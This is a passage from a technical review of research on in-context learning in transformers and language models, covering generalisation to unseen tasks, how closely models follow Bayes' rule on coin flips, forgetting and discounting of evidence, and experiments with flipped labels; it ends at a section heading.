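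A learner behaves this way when its hypothesis space contains only linear functions and its posterior settles on the nearest one. The shape of the error curve supports the same reading. For the transformers trained on linear and quadratic functions, the error on a new family peaked at exactly 20 examples, the same as the number of inputs. The error of least-squares fits is known to peak at the same point.

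Wang and colleagues trained transformers on up to a million linear tasks, far beyond the threshold of Raventós and colleagues, but this didn't improve performance on quadratic functions or small neural networks. Training on all three families did help with choosing between them. On four new kinds of function, including cubes and square roots, the transformer trained on all three did about as well as the best of the three trained on a single family. Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about this kind of selection, but the experiments are better evidence because one of the theorem's assumptions, as written, can't hold for inputs with more than one coordinate.

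Unfamiliar labels were easier to handle than unfamiliar rules. In another test, a linear function determined each example's class, and an arbitrary symbol stood for each class. A transformer trained on a wide enough range of symbols could use new ones, because it could look up an earlier example of the same class and copy its label. When Wang and colleagues replaced the linear function with a quadratic one, the transformer failed even with the right symbol in the prompt. A language model that labels film reviews "foo" and "bar" may likewise be applying a rule it already knows and copying the label from an earlier example.

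Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters. Some demonstrations paired a word with its antonym or translation spelled backwards. The model was more likely to reverse the letters of the query word than those of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple reversal is the more familiar task. The model may also have inferred the right task but been unable to do it without first writing down the unreversed word, which would be a failure of premise 4.

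A second test used a random linear rule to sort words into ten classes, based on 30 of the 4,096 numbers Llama uses to represent each word. Llama's accuracy stayed near chance (10%). It did much better when the prompt repeated ten word-label pairs and it only had to look up the answer. A small transformer trained on a simplified version of the task could do it, so the task isn't impossible to learn. But the rule is unrelated to the words' meanings, and people rarely ask for anything like it.

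Llama did better on a more natural task. Each sentence could be classified by its sentiment, subject or location, with the same nonsense labels for all three. With more examples, the model classified sentences by the intended criterion.

### How far a new task can be from the old ones

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, examined the cases between these two experiments. Each task was a linear function of ten inputs with a weight vector of length one, so it could be treated as a point on a sphere. They trained a transformer only on tasks in a cap around one pole and tested it on the whole sphere. When the cap extended less than about 120° from the pole, the transformer did well only inside it. With a larger cap, it did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. Noise with a variance of 0.25 raised the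 threshold to about 135°.

An exact Bayesian learner restricted to the cap couldn't do this. Suppose the cap extends to 135° and the new task lies at 175°. As the prompt grows, the learner settles on the nearest task in the cap, 40° away, and its squared error stays about 0.47 above the noise. Transformers beyond the threshold had low error on such tasks because they hadn't learned the Bayesian solution for the cap, as Goddard and colleagues point out.

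The threshold was about the same in three dimensions as in ten, although a 120° cap contains 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. Near-complete coverage of the sphere in training therefore does not seem to explain the threshold. In both cases, the most distant test tasks were at least 55° from any training task.

Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. With too few, the networks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They needed many tasks and a large cap to generalise to the whole sphere. Specialising helped networks trained on small caps, which needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares to make good predictions inside the cap.

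*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of one limit on what longer prompts can do, using tasks confined to a few subspaces. Suppose some training tasks depend only on the first two inputs and the rest only on the next two. A task that depends on all four has zero probability in training, but it is a weighted sum of training tasks, so it lies in their span. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention can solve such a task if the prompt is long enough. If the task also depends on a fifth input, the network does not use that input, however long the prompt is. For tasks tilted out of the span by an angle θ, a fraction sin²θ of the signal remains unexplained, which is a quarter at 30°. Networks with the GPT-2 architecture behaved the same way.

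The one-layer network also shows how a rare task differs from a missing one. Let λ be the variance of the training tasks' weights along some direction, T the total variance over all directions, and n the length of the training prompts. When the test prompt is very long, the trained network recovers this fraction of a new task's weight along that direction:

c = λ / [(1 + 1/n)λ + (T + σ²)/n]

Suppose twelve directions each have a variance of 1, a rare direction has a variance of 0.01, there is no noise, and the training prompt length n is 150. The network recovers 92% of the weight along a common direction and 11% along the rare one. Training on prompts a hundred times as long would raise recovery along the rare direction to 93%. If a direction has zero variance, the network recovers none of the weight along it, however long the prompts are.

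Training fixes c, so a longer prompt at test time doesn't raise it. An exact Bayesian learner would overcome the low prior as the prompt grew, but this network can't. Deeper transformers can adjust more flexibly to the prompt, so the formula shows only that a low prior can permanently limit a network that is too simple.

Transformers can fail on new tasks even when their training tasks span every dimension of the task space. This happened when Raventós and colleagues trained them on 64 random vectors, which span all eight dimensions, and when Goddard and colleagues trained them on a small cap, which still spans all ten. Within a linear family, a network seems to need training tasks that span the new one and are varied enough to stop it from specialising.

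### New instructions and new combinations

Tong and colleagues study two changes to a prompt, rewording the instruction and dividing the task into steps. They call an instruction unsupported if training never paired it with the intended task, even if its words are common. If training paired such an instruction with another task, exact Bayesian updating rules out the intended task as soon as the instruction appears.

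A real network can still respond differently, because it turns any instruction into numbers and computes an answer from them. Tong and colleagues therefore replace the zero probability with a finite score derived from a network. They then prove that enough demonstrations can overcome a single unsupported instruction, just as they can overcome a misleading one. For an actual network, the bound on the error has the form

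error ≤ βe^(−αN) + ε

where N is the number of demonstrations, α reflects how much evidence each one provides, and β collects fixed costs such as the unfavourable instruction. The last term, ε, bounds the difference between the network and the idealised predictor, and it needn't shrink as N grows. The training data don't determine the finite score either, so the theorem can't tell an author how a particular model will treat an unfamiliar instruction.

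They measured the difference in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic by gradually moving the numbers that represent an instruction away from those of a familiar one. At a quarter of the usual distance between trained instructions, the largest gap between the network's answer probabilities and the ideal ones averaged 0.13 with one demonstration and 0.10 with 64. At four times the usual distance, more demonstrations didn't bring the network closer to the ideal predictor. The gap was 0.53 with one and 0.56 with 64.

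Dividing a task into steps worked much better. Tong and colleagues trained transformers on three operations on the numbers 0 to 16, again with results wrapping round: adding 1, doubling, and subtracting 3. Doing them in that order turns x into 2x − 1, which never appeared in training as a task of its own. The table shows the transformers' error rates when they had to produce 2x − 1 directly and when the prompt provided a plan and demonstrations of each step.

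| Demonstrations | Direct answer | Plan with trained steps | Plan with untrained steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 46% | 88% |
| 4 | 97% | 7% | 88% |
| 16 | 96% | 2% | 90% |
| 64 | 97% | 0.8% | 90% |

Random guessing would be wrong 94% of the time, so even 64 demonstrations of the complete task didn't help. The untrained plan also had three steps and led to the same result, but its first two operations, x + 2 and 2x − 2, weren't in the training data. Writing out intermediate results therefore wasn't enough unless the network had learned each step.

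These networks were given the plan, and finding one may be the harder problem. Errors in a plan's steps also add up, so one unreliable step can ruin the result. Tong and colleagues saw this when they tested Llama 3.2 3B on seven-digit addition. A plan made of easier operations beat answering directly, but a plan that required additional seven-digit sums did worse than no plan. Some of the difference comes from extra training, because they had given the model 10,000 more examples of each operation in the successful plan and none for the other plan.

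### Networks trained on simulated datasets

The same questions arise with transformers that people use on real data, such as prior-data fitted networks. These networks train on many simulated tables and learn to predict missing labels. A user then puts a real table in the network's context, and it labels new rows without further training. The simulator acts as the prior, and anyone can inspect it, but it may not be able to produce data like the user's.

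Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show how more context can then lead to poor predictions. If the posterior settles on one simulated process, it settles on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the real data. That divergence has two parts:

KL(real ‖ simulated) = KL of the features + average KL of the labels given the features

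The user wants only the labels, but the learner minimises the sum. It may therefore select a process that describes the features well even if it predicts the labels badly.

Suppose the simulator makes only two kinds of table, each with one feature that is normally distributed around zero. In Narrow tables, the feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a simple rule gives the correct label nine times in ten. In Wide tables, the standard deviation is 3 and the labels are coin tosses. The user's table has a standard deviation of 3, and its labels follow the rule nine times in ten. The average log likelihood under Narrow is 2.90 nats per row below that of the true distribution, all because of the feature. Under Wide the shortfall is only 0.37 nats, all because of the labels. Each row therefore adds 2.53 nats on average to the log odds of Wide, and the learner soon gives both labels equal probability,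 even though the rule from Narrow tables would predict the user's labels correctly nine times in ten.

This wouldn't happen if the simulator chose the feature distribution and the labelling rule independently, because the prior would then include tables with wide features and the right rule. Kobialka and colleagues prove that with such a prior, the learner in the limit predicts labels as well as any process the simulator can produce. Without independence, the loss from choosing the wrong process can be arbitrarily large. Mixing simulators usually breaks the independence even if each simulator has it, and the makers of the widely used networks TabPFN and TabICL mix them.

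These results describe an ideal predictor, which a trained network only approximates. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Parametric Inference*, found that the approximation can be poor. They trained networks to read a dataset and infer the parameters of a statistical model, either as a single best estimate or as a full posterior. The single estimates generally predicted better, especially when there were many parameters, although in theory the full posterior should predict better. On one nonlinear regression problem, the error was 97 for the best single estimate and 276 for one of the posterior methods, though other posterior methods came close to the single estimate.

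Language models could have the same problem with features and labels, because they learn to predict the inputs in a document as well as the answers. If a prompt contains legal contracts, for example, the contracts may be evidence for tasks that usually accompany legal text. Ten more contracts would then add evidence for those tasks as well as for the intended one.

### From small networks to web text

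The seemingly conflicting results can be explained by which procedure the network learned. Ridge regression solves every linear task with suitable noise, including tasks not used in training, so a network trained with enough variety can learn it and apply it to new linear tasks. The same procedure gives wrong answers for quadratic functions, and training on more linear tasks only makes the network more likely to use it. Similarly, a network that can carry out three operations separately can combine them if the prompt leads it through the steps, but such a prompt doesn't teach it a fourth operation.

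It is much harder to say which of a language model's tasks belong to the same family. Raventós and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to divide a large body of text into tasks and measure their diversity. They cautiously suggest that a moderate diversity threshold like theirs could explain why language models handle many tasks that look unlike their training text. Wang and colleagues reply that such tasks may be less new than they look. For example, a model that identifies who wrote private messages may have learned from similar problems in public text.

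Tong and colleagues point out that searching even a complete copy of the training data would show only whether an instruction and a task occurred together in that sample, not whether the probability of their occurring together was zero. Another difficulty, shown by the regression experiments, is that a network can learn to solve tasks that certainly weren't in its training data.

These networks also differ from language models in scale, and it isn't clear whether that makes language models more or less likely to learn general procedures. In the main regression experiment, the network saw about 3,900 sequences per task when it trained on a list of 2¹⁵ tasks. Web text probably contains far more kinds of task, many of them rare, which should favour general procedures. But making the smaller regression networks deeper or wider raised their threshold, perhaps because larger networks can memorise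 more. The small networks in most of these experiments also had to answer immediately, while current language models can write out intermediate steps.

The request for opposite sentiment is probably closer to the composed task than to the quadratic functions. Language models are trained on a lot of sentiment classification and many pairs of opposites, even if the two are rarely combined. If a model keeps returning the true label, the arithmetic experiment suggests that asking it to write the ordinary label first and then its opposite may work better than adding more reversed examples.

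## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule

Premise 3 of the argument for convergence requires a model to revise how much weight it gives each possible task as the evidence warrants. Researchers have tested whether language models do this by giving them problems simple enough to have a known answer, or by checking whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another.

### Biased coins

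If a learner starts out treating every rate of heads as equally likely and then sees k heads in n flips, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next flip is heads. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) compared models of about 2 to 8 billion parameters with this kind of standard. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were also trained to follow instructions.

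Gupta and colleagues prompted models with 50 unfinished sentences, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". They took each model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" and rescaled them to add up to one. They then scored the model by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a coin, this equals the absolute difference between the model's probability of heads and the correct one. A model that gives heads 70% when the coin lands heads 20% of the time scores 0.5.

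Every model favoured heads before it had any information about the coin. Gupta and colleagues then stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences of the form "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." The base models generally still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%, whatever the stated rate. The instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated rate was 0% or 100%.

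Sample flips worked much better than the statement. Three flips helped markedly and more brought the models closer, but some gap remained even after 100. Any learner would have some of that gap, because the share of heads in 100 flips of a fair coin differs from the true rate by about four percentage points on average. Model size made little difference. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the largest model mostly did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

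A model may be able to report a stated rate but barely use it when predicting the next flip. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models either continue a sequence of flips or estimate how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. When the share of heads in a 64-flip record rose by ten percentage points, Llama 3.1 8B's probability of heads on the next flip rose by about seven points. The same increase in a stated rate raised it by only 0.1 points. The model's estimates for the next 100 tosses closely followed the stated rate and hardly changed with the record. The two kinds of answer differed less in larger models.

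Larger models can also update too much. For *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger models' often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The prompt was "Predict the next flip", so a large model may have been picking the more likely side instead of estimating the rate. Showing the same flips all in one message noticeably changed the smaller models' predictions.

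In another of their tests, models saw a person's film ratings and had to infer which of four types of viewer the person was. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions of how the person would rate another film. In the Bayesian reading, a model's answer follows directly from its posterior over tasks, but these models' answers didn't, so a model may infer the task correctly and still respond wrongly.

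### Checking a model against itself

Some requirements of Bayes' rule can be checked without knowing the right answer. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used one that statisticians call the martingale property. Suppose the learner with the uniform prior has seen three heads in four flips, so it gives heads a probability of 2/3. It now invents the next flip itself and adds it to the record. Its prediction becomes 5/7 if it invents heads and 4/7 if it invents tails. The average, weighted by how often it invents each, is

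2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

An invented flip contains no new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average. More generally, a model's forecast for the next observation must equal its average forecast for any later one:

p(next observation | data) = p(k-th next observation | data), for every k

This property holds for any Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a language model to simulate the remaining patients in a clinical trial. If the property fails, the forecast for a patient can depend on the order in which the model simulates the others.

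Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They also checked whether each value a model invented predicted distant later values as well as the next one. With 50 real coin flips and 25 invented ones, most models passed, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with 100 invented flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. The largest GPT-3 did better on coins than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so newer models weren't more Bayesian here. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may be the reason.

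Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. They also point out that occasional lapses add up, so the failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than they look. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Lapses made while inventing data matter less in prompting, because the person writing the prompt usually supplies the demonstrations.

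Passing the test is also weak evidence that a model uses all its data. In the example above, the learner's prediction of 2/3 comes from counts of four heads and two tails, including one of each from the prior. If it halved both counts before adding each flip, it would predict 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails, and the average would still be 2/3. A learner can therefore have the martingale property while giving old evidence less and less weight.

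Another of their checks can detect such forgetting. They measured how much the continuations a model generated differed from one another. This variation should decrease at a known rate as the real data accumulate, but it decreased too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the right rate.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, tested models on ordinary sentences. They might compare "My favourite author is Jane Austen" with the same sentence about Charles Dickens, and use "I prefer reading subtle irony" as evidence. They measured how probable the model found the evidence after each author, and how much the evidence changed the odds between the authors. Bayes' rule requires

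change in log odds = log [p(evidence | Austen) / p(evidence | Dickens)]

Both sides come from the same model, so a model can pass with mistaken ideas about Austen, provided that it applies them consistently.

For base models of up to about 15 billion parameters, the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 comparisons rose with model size, for example from 0.66 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.74 for the 8-billion one. However, every model's odds moved less than its own likelihoods implied. Among the ten models the paper lists in detail, the slope of the actual change against the required change ranged from 0.30 to 0.48, when it should have been 1. Larger models usually had steeper slopes.

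If a slope of 0.48 also applied to demonstrations, a prompt would need about twice as many as Bayes' rule implies. This would be equivalent to tempering the posterior with a power of 0.48. But random error in the measured likelihoods flattens the slope, which may explain some of the shortfall. The slopes were also lower when the model assigned the evidence passage a very low probability, and many of the test passages were long and unusual.

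More recent models also differ in how much their confidence changes with evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports how models' confidence in scientific hypotheses changed as they read up to 16 pieces of evidence. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds on the correct answer by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and by 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, the smallest change of any model. A model that already knew some of the evidence from training should change its odds less, so a smaller change isn't necessarily worse.

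### A formula for slow updating

The tipping point described earlier follows from a formula that Bigelow and colleagues derive. They start with Bayes' rule in log-odds form and assume that a task's log-likelihood drops by a fixed amount for each label that contradicts it. If all N demonstrations fit the intended task and contradict its rival, the evidence for the intended task is proportional to N, as it would be for an ideal learner.

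They then bring in a regularity from earlier experiments. A language model's loss on the n-th example in a prompt, meaning how badly it predicts that example, falls roughly as a power law:

L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A/n^α

Here L(∞) is the loss that would remain after unlimited examples, and A and α are constants. For α below 1, the losses above L(∞) add up to about A × N^(1−α)/(1−α) over N examples. Dividing this by the ideal learner's total, N, gives a discount of γN^(−α), where γ = A/(1−α). Multiplying the ideal evidence by the discount gives

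log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds. At α = 1/2, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so the hundredth demonstration adds only about a twentieth as much as the first. The derivation takes the power law from observation, so it describes the slowdown without explaining it.

One test of the formula had Llama 3.1 8B label the sentiment of financial news with the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative" swapped. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's actual probabilities. The correlation was 0.87 for personality traits that the model was already inclined to express, such as an interest in science or music. The model needed substantially more examples to adopt the swapped labels than to express the traits, which is consistent with a lower prior for the swapped labels.

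These correlations don't establish that the evidence keeps growing. Bigelow and colleagues also varied the strength of activation steering, a method that changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. To test the formula, they withheld data at some steering strengths, not at the longest prompt lengths. They also fitted the formula to averages over many prompts of the same length, which could form a smooth curve even if the model switched abruptly to the new labels at a different point in each prompt.

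### Discounting, forgetting and plateaus

Whether more context eventually leads a model to the intended task depends on how the model departs from Bayes' rule. Power-law discounting delays convergence but doesn't prevent it when α is below 1, because N^(1−α) still grows without limit.

Exponential forgetting has a different effect. Before each new demonstration, the learner multiplies its log odds by a factor f between 0 and 1. If each demonstration then adds e to the log odds, the total after N of them is

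log odds = f^N × b + e × (1 − f^N)/(1 − f)

The prior's contribution, f^N × b, shrinks toward zero, so even a very bad prior does no lasting harm. But the total evidence can never exceed e/(1 − f). With f = 0.9, this cap equals ten demonstrations at full strength, so a short run of wrong labels can always cancel the accumulated evidence. The learner's estimates also never settle. For a fair coin, its estimated rate of heads would still be off by about nine percentage points on average, however many flips it had seen.

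Suppose instead that the influence of the demonstrations fades but that of the prior doesn't, which is plausible for a language model because a prompt leaves its weights unchanged. The log odds then level off at b + e/(1 − f). If that value is below zero, the model never gives the intended task better than even odds, however many demonstrations the prompt contains.

The table shows the probability of the intended task under each rule. The prior odds are a million to one against it, each demonstration is twice as probable under it, and f is 0.9.

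| Demonstrations | Bayes' rule | Power law, α = 1/2 | Prior and demonstrations fade | Only demonstrations fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 42% | below 0.1% |
| 20 | 51% | below 0.1% | 99% | below 0.1% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 400 | above 99.9% | 51% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The learner that forgets everything reaches the intended task before the ideal learner because it discards the bad prior. After 100 demonstrations, the power law and the plateau give the same probability, so an author who has seen no progress by then can't tell whether another 900 would solve the problem or have no effect.

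Gupta and colleagues compared the models' updates with those of a learner that multiplies its counts of heads and tails by a factor f before adding each flip. This exponential forgetting described the models' updates well, in some cases almost perfectly. The best-fitting values of f ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, equivalent to a memory of 1.4 to 11 flips. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) found the same pattern with dice and normally distributed numbers in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*.

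But in both experiments, the source changed halfway through. The coin that Gupta and colleagues used to fit f landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. A Bayesian learner that allowed for such a change would also give old flips less weight. The fitted factors therefore don't show how quickly a model discounts earlier demonstrations when they all come from the same task.

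Li and colleagues provide better evidence, because their prompts stated that the new flips came from the same coin. They followed a record of n flips with m new ones and fitted the model's prediction as

prediction = c + a × (share of heads in the record) + S × (share of heads in the new flips)

The ratio w = m × a/S measures how many new flips the old record is worth. For an exact Bayesian learner, w equals n.

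When the models predicted the next flip, old records counted for much less than that. In Llama 3.1 8B, a record of 64 flips counted for 17 new ones, and lengthening the record beyond 32 flips hardly raised the number. In Qwen3-8B, records of any length counted for between 3 and 7 new flips. Both results resemble forgetting. In Qwen3.8-27B, a record counted for about a third of its length at every length tested, so longer records kept counting for more.

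No single forgetting factor fits these results. Gupta and colleagues' best value for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was 0.47. With that factor, any record followed by 16 new flips would count as less than a thousandth of a flip, not 17. The prompt's layout also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues put the 16 new flips on the same line as a 64-flip record, Llama gave no weight to the new ones, which is the opposite of forgetting old evidence. It gave them nearly twice the weight that Bayes' rule would when they were on a separate line with a heading.

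Power-law discounting is still possible, because a discount that applied equally to old and new flips would cancel out of w. Power-law discounting fits the averaged data on flipped labels and harmless traits well at the lengths tested, but those data don't rule out a plateau on longer prompts. The direct evidence for exponential forgetting comes mainly from cases where the source changes. Plateaus matter most for flipped labels, which the next section covers.

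The question at the end of the prompt can also affect whether a model treats an instruction as a fixed rule or as ordinary evidence. Li and colleagues instructed six models to assume a particular rate of heads and then showed them 16 new flips. No model revised the rate when asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, but four of the six did when asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

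Among nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, the largest were no better than the smallest at giving 64 flips their correct weight. The models' estimates gave a record of the 64 flips the weight of 20 to 53 flips. They gave a summary of the same flips, such as "48 H outcomes and 16 T outcomes", the weight of 9 to 151 flips.

Written reasoning corrected this in three of the Qwen models. Before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave both the record and the summary a weight of 58 to 67 flips. Claude Opus 5.5, which always reasons first, and Gemini 4 Argon also gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. The Qwen models' answers followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Someone writing a prompt with many demonstrations could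 try asking the model to count how many fit each possible rule before it answers, though Li and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning only on coin flips.

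## Context that contradicts what the model learned in training

To test whether context can overcome what a model learned in training, researchers flip the labels on the examples in a prompt. In a sentiment task, for instance, they label glowing reviews "negative" and scathing ones "positive". The results of the early studies seem to conflict.

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations of each class and flipped a growing share of the labels. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped rule would score below 50%. When they flipped every label, the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it gave the flipped label 77.5% of the time. The largest GPT-3 model's score fell only to about 50%, and smaller models changed their answers little.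 Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override their training in this way.

Instruction tuning seemed to make it harder for models to follow flipped labels. Google's PaLM followed them often enough that its accuracy against the original labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never followed them more often than chance. But text-davinci-002 could follow flipped labels despite being instruction-tuned, so other details of training must matter too.

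Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, reached a more mixed conclusion with Llama and Falcon models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the models' predictions after every demonstration until the context window was full. With flipped labels, accuracy rose significantly above chance, but confidence levelled off lower than with ordinary labels. The paper measured confidence by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. Flipping the labels raised the entropy of Llama 2 7B's predictions by 0.52 for film reviews and 0.75 for news topics. For the 70-billion version, the increases were 0.17 and 1.00, so the larger model didn't always come closer to its usual confidence. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but stopped making a difference as demonstrations accumulated.

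The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Some prompts had ordinary labels in the first half and flipped labels in the second, and others had the reverse. Both had equal numbers of each, but the models favoured whichever kind came last.

Agarwal and colleagues used much longer prompts, with hundreds of demonstrations, in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024). Liu cites their work in *In-Context Fixation* (2026) as showing that such prompts can overcome a model's biases. Krishna Kumar cites it in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) as showing that smaller models struggle even with these prompts.

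### Why the early results differ

Wei and colleagues mostly stopped at 32 demonstrations and counted only which label was most probable. Both choices can hide learning. Suppose that, for every review, a model gives the flipped label a probability of 5% without demonstrations, 45% after 32 and 60% after 100. Its accuracy on the flipped labels would be 0% after 32 demonstrations and 100% after 100, even though more than four-fifths of the change in log odds happened during the first 32.

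Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels in a prompt barely lower accuracy, which suggested that models ignore the labels. But Kossen and colleagues found that when a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered the probability of the correct answer, and the effect grew with the length of the prompt.

The plateau and the preference for later examples may be connected. If early demonstrations lose influence but the prior doesn't, the log odds level off. Suppose the prior odds are a thousand to one against flipped labels, and the demonstrations can add at most 8 to the natural log odds. The odds for the flipped task then level off at about 3 to 1 in favour, a probability of 75%. With ordinary labels, the prior and the demonstrations favour the same answer, and the odds reach about three million to one. The model would get most flipped labels right but never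 become as confident as it does with ordinary labels, much as Kossen and colleagues observed.

Their experiments don't show that the plateau is permanent, because the context window was full and they couldn't add more demonstrations. A very slow rise, like the one in Bigelow and colleagues' discounting formula, could look flat over that range. Their evidence that later examples count more comes from prompts whose labels changed partway through, so, like the experiments with a changing coin, it may not apply to consistent demonstrations.

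A probability of 75% is enough if the author only wants the most probable label. The plateau is a more serious problem if the author uses the probabilities themselves, for example to decide which reviews a person should check.

### Small models and a score that is always zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on up to eight flipped demonstrations. The paper reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition and concludes that prompts can't make models of this size adopt flipped labels. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can be both "positive" and "negative", so even a model that reversed every label would score zero.

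It is more informative to measure how often the answers match the demonstrated labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B matched the flipped labels for 52.6% of the reviews in one film dataset and 51.6% in another, which is close to chance, but the share was still rising. The table shows this share for the first dataset, calculated from the accuracies Krishna Kumar reports.

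| Model | 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 22% | 17% | 34% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 13% | 24% | 31% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 22% | 35% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 13% | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 10% | 15% | 27% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 13% | 12% | 15% | 18% |

All six models matched more flipped labels with eight demonstrations than with four. The test stopped at eight, so it doesn't show how many they would have matched with more demonstrations. Some of the matches are ordinary mistakes, since these models also mislabel 6 to 9% of the reviews when the demonstrations are correct.

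The base Llama model passed 50% with eight demonstrations, while the much larger GPT-3 only reached chance with 32. The comparison is rough because the GPT-3 figure averages several tasks, but it suggests that parameter count isn't all that matters. Newer models of the same size have usually trained on far more text.

Krishna Kumar's prompts also kept the instruction "Classify the sentiment of the following review as POS or NEG". In the Bayesian reading, this instruction is evidence for ordinary labels, so the demonstrations had to outweigh both it and the prior. Removing the instruction, or replacing it with a description of the flip, would have tested the prior more fairly.

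### Training on the same examples

Someone who can change the model's weights can train it on the flipped examples instead of putting them in the prompt. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using Gemma 2 27B in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*. The model read a list of walking directions and had to decide whether they led back to the starting point, answering "No" if they did and "Yes" if they didn't. It did very poorly when the examples were only in the prompt and much better after fine-tuning. It did best when fine-tuned on prompts that contained several examples.

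Both methods used the same examples, so those examples must have contained enough information to identify the flipped task. The prompted model did not make full use of that information. Fine-tuning has the advantage that it can go through the examples many times and change the prior itself.

Bornschein and colleagues also added a sentence to each example, in both training and testing, saying that all the answers were flipped. This considerably improved both kinds of fine-tuned model. Kossen and colleagues' prompts stopped helping once there were many demonstrations, so a model may need training to keep benefiting from such a sentence.

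### When demonstrated labels mislead

Models can also follow demonstrated labels when they shouldn't. Liu had six base models (0.8 to 8 billion parameters) label short descriptions, such as "barks, fetches sticks", as "dog" or "cat". With balanced demonstrations, the models labelled 51 to 86% of the dogs correctly. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", no model labelled more than 12% of them correctly.

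Eight identical labels are good evidence that the task is to answer "cat" every time, so this may not be a failure to use what the model knows about dogs. If an author picked cats and dogs equally often, eight "cat" labels in a row would have a probability of 1 in 256. They would be certain if the task were always to answer "cat", so seeing them multiplies the odds of that task, relative to telling cats from dogs, by 256. A single "dog" label would rule it out. Consistent with this, Qwen3-8B got 42% of the dogs right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

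Liu accepts that this explains the identical labels but argues that it can't explain a second experiment, in which the labels were drawn from five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", in no meaningful order. The models put 42 to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would find such labels uninformative and go back to "dog". This conclusion seems hasty, because all eight labels are nonsense words, which is strong evidence that the next one will be too, even if they don't show which word it will be.

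Liu also decoded the internal state of Llama 3.2 1B layer by layer. The correct answer almost always ranked first in the middle layers but no longer did by layer 14 of 16. Liu argues that this rules out a Bayesian explanation, because Bayesian inference would not compute the right answer and then discard it. But a network that averages over several tasks must compute each task's answer before weighting them, so "dog" could appear and then be outweighed. The decoding does show that the model had the necessary skill.

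The effect of order is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule. One correctly labelled example of a dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first. Liu recommends ending a prompt with an example from a different class. Someone who copies eight recent emails into a prompt, all of which happen to be urgent, could avoid the problem by adding a non-urgent email at the end.

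### Pictures that contradict expectations

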